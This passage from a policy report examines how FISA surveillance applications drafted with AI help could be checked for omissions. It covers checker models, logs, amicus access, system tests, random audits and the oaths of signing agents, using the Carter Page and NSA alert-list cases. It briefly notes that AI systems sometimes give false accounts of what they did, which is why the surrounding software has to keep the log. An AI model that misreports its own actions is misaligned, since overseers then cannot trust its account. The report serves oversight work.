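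The checking model would first read only the case file, so that the agents' theory does not influence it. It would list every fact that weakens the case for anything the government must show, or that casts doubt on any informant the government relies on. Software would mark which of these facts the application mentions, and the reviewer would read the rest in the original documents. The drafting lawyer would then either add each important missing fact or explain to the judge in writing why it does not belong.

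The Justice Department already checks applications for completeness by hand, but this is slower than using software and happens after the court has ruled. Klein counted 95 of these reviews between May 2020 and March 2021 and called them labor-intensive. He urged Congress to fund automated tools to supplement them. A lawyer usually can't read a long file in the seven days between a draft and a ruling, but software can.

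Someone still has to review the applications the software flags. In the medical experiment by Fox and colleagues, the best list-based method caught 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the sound ones. If a checker did equally well on a year's 254 applications, and 25 of them omitted a material fact, it would flag about 9 of the 25 flawed applications and 14 of the 229 sound ones. The reviewer would look into 23 applications, and 16 flawed ones would get through. Current models may do much better, but a case file is much harder to search than a single transcript.

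Klein also wanted reviewers to separate what the FBI knew when it first applied from what it learned later, though emptywheel objected that this would weaken the Page findings. A dated copy for each filing helps here too, because reviewers can see which facts the FBI already held in October and which reached it in time for the January renewal. They can then judge each application by what the bureau knew when it filed.

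Agents would object that this search amounts to a second investigation in every case, and that some cases can't wait. In an emergency, though, FISA already lets the Attorney General start surveillance and apply to the court within seven days, so the search could run during that week.

### Replaying the first Carter Page application

This report uses the Inspector General's list of seven errors to consider how these two checks would have done in October 2016. The analysis is original and has the benefit of hindsight.

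| Error in the first application | A tested source link | What a search of the file had to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Page's relationship with another agency, left out | Misses it | The agency's August 2016 memorandum, or a 2009 interview record in the Woods File |
| Steele's reporting "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings" | Catches it, if the link must lead to the handling agent | |
| Doubts about Person 1, left out | Misses it | Steele's remarks to the team, and a separate FBI investigation of Person 1 |
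| Steele had shared his findings only with his client and the FBI | Catches it, from a document in the Woods File | |
| Papadopoulos's denial, left out | Misses it | His recorded conversation with an informant |
| Page's statement that he had never met Manafort, left out | Misses it | Page's recorded conversation in August |
| Page's denials about Sechin and Divyekin, left out | Misses it | The October conversation that the application quoted |

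Source links could have caught two of the seven errors. The false statement about whom Steele had told would have been easier to catch, because the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that a document in the Woods File contradicted it. The claim about Steele's record would have passed a careless check, because an internal FBI memorandum contained the same phrase. To catch the second error, the program would have had to reject the memorandum and require confirmation from the agent who handled Steele, as FBI rules already did.

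The other five errors were omissions, which took a search to find. In two cases, the link would have led a reader close to the omitted information. The "open checkbook" remark came from the same conversation as Page's denials about Sechin and Divyekin, so a checker that read the whole record, not just the linked passage, could have found the denials.

The replay also shows how much the check depends on what the frozen copy includes. The FBI had opened separate cases on Page, Papadopoulos, Manafort and Michael Flynn, another Trump adviser, so a copy of Page's case alone might have left out Papadopoulos's denial. The investigation of Person 1 was probably in yet another file, and the FBI opened it only a few days before filing the application. A copy made with the advance draft, a week before the ruling, could have missed it. The FBI would therefore have to copy related cases too, look up each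 important source in its other records, and repeat the search just before the judge rules.

Finding these facts might not have stopped the surveillance. Agents later gave reasons for discounting some of them, and a judge might have found those reasons convincing. But the judge would have weighed the facts, which nobody outside the FBI and the Justice Department could do in 2016.

### Keeping prompts, drafts and logs

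When an agent reads a file and decides that an interview does not matter, the decision leaves no record. Using AI could make that step visible if the agency kept the instructions it gave the software, a list of the documents the software opened, every draft, and each change a person made. The application would also list for the approver what the AI had done, such as searching the file, summarizing the interviews and writing the first version.

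Records of how an application was prepared and reviewed catch few errors on their own, but they help a reviewer trace an error to its source. For example, an instruction to "find the strongest evidence that the target is a foreign agent" would explain why an application left out everything else. A log of which documents each supervisor opened, and for how long, would also supply the evidence of careful review that the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found generally missing from Woods Files.

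The software around the model has to produce the log, because AI systems sometimes give false accounts of what they have done. Even a reliable log shows only that the model opened a document, not why it left a fact out. The agency should also keep every draft. California's law on police reports requires keeping only the first draft, which may not be the one the officer used.

Axon did not save AI drafts of police reports because they would create "disclosure headaches". This is less of a concern for FISA applications, because targets almost never see the papers and the agency could keep the drafts as secret as the rest of the file. A better objection to saving drafts is that staff may do their real work in tools that keep no log, or copy a summary out by hand. Auditors could look for text with no recorded origin, but they wouldn't always find it.

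Disclosure also works only if the agency knows where it is using AI. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that suppliers may build AI into their products, and that the FBI usually lacks the technical details to verify this. An agent could therefore honestly answer "no" when asked about AI and be wrong. Requiring a list of the software used to handle the facts would be safer. The NCSC publishes separate guidance for judges on acknowledged and unacknowledged AI evidence, and such a list would move some material from the unacknowledged category to the acknowledged one.

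### An amicus who can open the file

An amicus normally argues from the papers the government files. For this check, the amicus would search the frozen copy on the target's behalf before the judge ruled. The amicus could find omissions that the court's own reviewer had thought unimportant, and notice when the facts are accurate but the interpretation is one-sided. Someone whose job is to think of innocent explanations might have pointed out that the audited target who voiced support for an organization was probably trying to provoke law enforcement officers.

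Others have proposed versions of the idea. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency wanted an independent lawyer to challenge draft warrants as a defense lawyer might. Klein suggested that the FBI and the Justice Department consider regular internal "red teams", staff who attack their own side's case, in the most sensitive matters. He thought they could check confirmation bias without slowing urgent applications too much. A red team is easier to set up than an independent lawyer's review because its members already have clearance and access. But they work for the departments that want the order, and the economists' model of advocates suggests people search harder when finding something counts as success for them.

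Having an appointed lawyer check an application against the underlying documents used to cost too much in all but a few cases. A lawyer who has to read thousands of documents in a week will find little, but with a good search tool the same lawyer can search for every statement in which the target denies something, or every recorded doubt about an informant. Five applications a week is still too many for the handful of people the surveillance courts now appoint each year, so the court could start with sensitive investigations and with applications whose facts an AI system selected.

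The agencies would worry most about their informants, because their names are in the file. Klein and his colleagues read the nineteen applications in a secure room, with Americans' names cut to a first name and last initial, which shows that outsiders can review such material safely. The precedent is only partial, because they did not see the underlying evidence. Masked names would also make it harder for an amicus to discover that the FBI was investigating one of its own sources, so someone with the full names would have to check for this.

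### Testing the system itself

The direct way to check a court filing's description of a database is to use the database. Someone who did not build or run the system would try each thing the filing describes. If the government tells the court that the system deletes Americans' calls after 30 days, the tester would look for one that is 31 days old. The court's rules already require the government to submit a memorandum before using a new surveillance technique, and that would be a good time for the test.

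Judge Reggie Walton ordered a similar check in 2009, though he left the testing to the NSA. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order, Docket Number BR 08-13* (2009) required a sworn statement that the NSA's technical fixes "have been tested and demonstrated to be successful". He had good reason to require this. In another case before the court, the NSA discovered only in January 2009 that a filter meant to prevent excess collection had not worked since its site started up in July 2008. In a related incident, a newly installed system lacked a software patch that might have prevented the problem.

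This check takes more work when AI is involved. An application may describe the same tool that drafted it, and the tool's behavior can change with every new version. Just Security warns that language models would expand what the government can do with data collected under section 702 and erode the rules on its use. A court that approved rules for analysts typing in search terms might not realize that a model was answering their questions from the same data. The tester would have to ask the model about an American and see which messages it used.

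Agencies often buy AI tools whose code they cannot inspect. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up* reports that a federal memorandum, M-25-21, still expects agencies to test these tools by putting systematic questions to them. This is sensible for a drafting tool, because the tester can give it an old case file with known facts and read what it writes. A test only shows how a system behaves at the time, so the agency would have to repeat it after each significant change.

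### Replaying the alert list

The NSA's alert list is a good case for this check because the false description of it was specific. In August 2006 the NSA told the court that every foreign number on the list had met the suspicion standard. The analysis below of how a tester could have checked that claim is original to this report.

The tester would have drawn ten numbers from the list and looked each one up in the table where the NSA recorded its approvals. By January 2009 the agency had approved only about 11 percent of the listed numbers, so the chance of drawing ten approved ones would have been almost zero. The proportion in 2006 is unknown, but even if half the numbers had been approved, all ten would have passed only about once in a thousand tries. The test would have required access to both tables and someone assigned to compare them, but no special engineering skill.

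A test based on the court papers could have exposed the error 29 months before the Justice Department's lawyers did. It would not have prevented the violation, because a tester who works from the court papers can't test what they leave out. The NSA's original application never mentioned the alert list, and the court first read about it twelve weeks after the collection began.

For the same reason, the test would have missed the second automated tool, which the NSA itself found only in February 2009. The tester could have found it by starting from the call records instead of the filing and listing every program and person that read them. That list would also have included the 31 analysts who searched the records without realizing they were doing so. So the hands-on test needs to try what the government describes and also look for anything the description leaves out.

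### Random audits

Suppose an agency audits 5 percent of its applications at random, and 20 of that year's applications are flawed. Each flawed application has a 95 percent chance of escaping the audit, so the chance that all 20 escape is 0.95 to the 20th power, or 36 percent. The audit therefore has a 64 percent chance of including at least one. If the auditors notice a flaw only half the time, each flawed application has a 97.5 percent chance of escaping discovery, and the chance of catching at least one falls to 40 percent.

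| Share audited | Audits a year, out of 254 | Chance of catching at least one of 20, if auditors always spot the flaw | If they spot it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 64% | 40% |
| 14% | 36 | 95% | 77% |
| 28% | 71 | 99.9% | 95% |

The larger audits are more feasible than they look. The Justice Department did 95 completeness reviews in under a year, more than the 71 in the bottom row, though it may not have kept up that pace. If AI can do the first pass through a file, the same lawyers could review more files.

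An agency can learn that it has a problem by catching a single flawed application, but each agent may have little chance of being caught. If 5 percent of applications are audited and auditors miss half the flaws, the chance is 2.5 percent for an agent who leaves out an awkward fact. To deter someone who simply weighed the odds, the penalty would have to be more than 40 times as bad as losing the order. But most of the agents in the known cases do not seem to have calculated this way. Those in the Page case mostly said that they could not remember why they had left a fact out, had overlooked it or had not thought it important. Audits help mainly by teaching agents that such facts matter to other people.

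A small audit that finds no flaws is weak evidence that the other applications are sound. If 13 randomly chosen applications all turned out to be sound, as many as one in five of the rest could still be flawed.

Klein suggested reviewing the accuracy of every application about an American in a sensitive investigation soon after the court approves it, and focusing the remaining reviews on other Americans. This protects people where a mistake does the most harm, but it can't show how often ordinary applications contain mistakes. An agency could review every sensitive case and a random sample of the others.

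Penalties can also backfire. If agents feared punishment for any omission, they would include everything, and a fact that clears the target might be buried deep in the application. Klein found that applications were sometimes repetitive, and that the importance of each fact often emerged only after close reading. He wanted the one-page summary that accompanies each application to become a formal part of it. Requiring that page to list the strongest facts against the request would make them harder to bury. Klein also wanted reviewers to count errors that bear on probable cause separately from those that do not, a distinction that becomes essential if penalties depend on the count. Consequences could also apply to an office instead of a person. For example, after a serious omission, a quarter of the office's applications could be audited the following year, without anyone having to prove intent.

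### Someone who swears to the facts

FISA already requires a federal officer to swear to the facts, and AI drafting should not dilute that duty. Unless a specific person is responsible for what an application leaves out, nobody has a reason to look for omissions. That person should be an agent who knows the case and has read the sources behind the most important facts, not just the draft.

Oaths have failed before even when the signer was sincere, because the signer did not know the facts. In August 2006, on the day the NSA filed its first report on the alert list, a judge asked the agency's witness to affirm that the report was accurate to the best of their knowledge, and the witness did. In the last Page renewal, the supervisor who would swear to the facts asked the right question but got an email that a lawyer colleague had altered. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Misc.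 19-02 Order* (2019) describes the lawyer's conduct as apparently intended to mislead the supervisor.

AI widens this gap. An agent who spent months on a case knows things that never reached the application, whereas one who reads an AI summary the night before signing may know only the summary. A more useful oath would distinguish material the signer read in the original from material that software selected, and would list the checks run and any unresolved objections. Since the Agent X case, the High Court in London has similarly told agencies that a corporate witness must name the people who supplied the facts.

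Penalties for an agent who signs an application should depend on what the agent could control, such as claiming to have read a document they had not opened, which would be visible in the logs. Otherwise, agents could fairly complain that they are being held responsible for a machine's mistakes.

### When the writer and the checker miss the same fact

As an invented example, suppose an AI writer overlooks 10 percent of the facts in a target's favor and an AI checker overlooks 30 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 3 percent of those facts get past both. If the checker overlooks everything the writer overlooked, the full 10 percent gets through and the check adds nothing.

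A checker similar to the model that drafted the application is likely to miss many of the same mistakes, since Carro and colleagues found that a panel of identical AI judges corrected its mistakes less well than a mixed one. Using a checker from another company helps, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. If both have learned that spies routinely deny being spies, both may treat a denial as worthless. Human approvers share assumptions too, so shared assumptions are not a reason to drop the second check.

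Before relying on the checker, an agency can measure how often it misses the same facts as the writer. The agency could add invented facts in the target's favor to copies of closed case files and count how many both miss. Investigators have already listed what was missing in the Page case, but that list is public and probably in newer models' training data. The Justice Department's completeness reviews would make a better test, since any omissions they found are not public.

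### Facts nobody wrote down

All these methods depend on records, and some of the most important information in the Page case was never put in the right record. FBI officials traveled abroad in late 2016 to ask people who had worked with Steele about him, and heard both good and bad things, but the FBI did not put what they learned in Steele's informant file. In early 2017 the FBI unit that reviews informants found nothing among the Crossfire Hurricane team's material that corroborated Steele's election reports, but it left this out of its written report, so the team never heard about it. In June 2017 an FBI lawyer and the Justice Department lawyer drafting the last renewal talked by phone for 28 minutes just before the email about Page's past was passed on, and an email can't show what they discussed.

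If agents know that someone will search their notes more thoroughly, they may write fewer. The reviewer therefore needs to interview each informant's handler briefly and ask what would make them doubt the source. This would take an hour and could reveal things that no file search would. In the Page case, the reviewer would have interviewed Steele's handler, whom nobody had asked about the description of his source. Transcription software makes it easy to keep a record of such interviews, but a handler can still forget something or lie.

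### Staff and secrecy

A small staff could probably do these checks. If a reviewer took three working days to go through what the software flagged in each application, 254 applications would take about 760 days, or the full working year of three or four people. At ten days each, the work would take eleven or twelve people. These estimates leave out interviews, system tests and the amicus's work, and nobody has tried these checks, so the true number could be several times higher.

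Hiring specialist lawyers and technical staff may be harder than paying for them. Klein called specialist lawyers' time the main limit on reviews, and the Inspector General's audit of AI found that a lack of money and difficulty hiring and keeping technical staff were holding the FBI back. An agency short of engineers will have them build tools before it has them test any, which is a good reason to give testers a separate budget.

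Checking secret files carries two risks. Every extra copy of a case file is another target for a foreign intelligence service. Another agency might also stop sharing papers like the memorandum about Page with the FBI if it expected a court reviewer to read them. Keeping the frozen copy on isolated machines inside an FBI building, and having the reviewer read it there, would reduce both risks.

The public would also have trouble learning whether these checks worked. A law requiring publication is not enough, because the government has missed publication deadlines. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, found that the court's March opinion was still secret almost two weeks after the legal deadline. Totals, such as how many applications the auditors selected and how many had material omissions, would reveal little about any investigation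 and be easier to publish than an opinion.

### Judges as investigators

If the reviewer answers to the court, the court starts to look like part of the investigation. A judge whose staff had spent a week reviewing an FBI file might feel some ownership of the case and be slower to admit later that the surveillance was a mistake. American judges usually decide cases on what the parties bring them, and FISA bases the finding of probable cause on the facts the applicant submits. The applicant could therefore challenge a refusal based on a document only the court's reviewer had seen.

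The reviewer can avoid most of this by making no decisions. When the search turns up a contrary fact, the reviewer points it out to the government's lawyer and the judge, and the judge uses the existing power to demand more information. The government then files the document, explains why it thinks the fact does not matter, or withdraws the request. The judge still rules on the government's own submission, and the reviewer does not choose targets or suggest new lines of inquiry.

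Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner has inspectors who can open an agency's files, and the Judicial Commissioners have not become investigators as a result. In the Agent X case, the inspectors read MI5's file correctly but dropped their finding after the agency denied it. A reviewer at the American court would face the same pressure from an agency with more staff and more knowledge of the case. It would help a good deal if the government could answer a document from its file only with another document from the same period.
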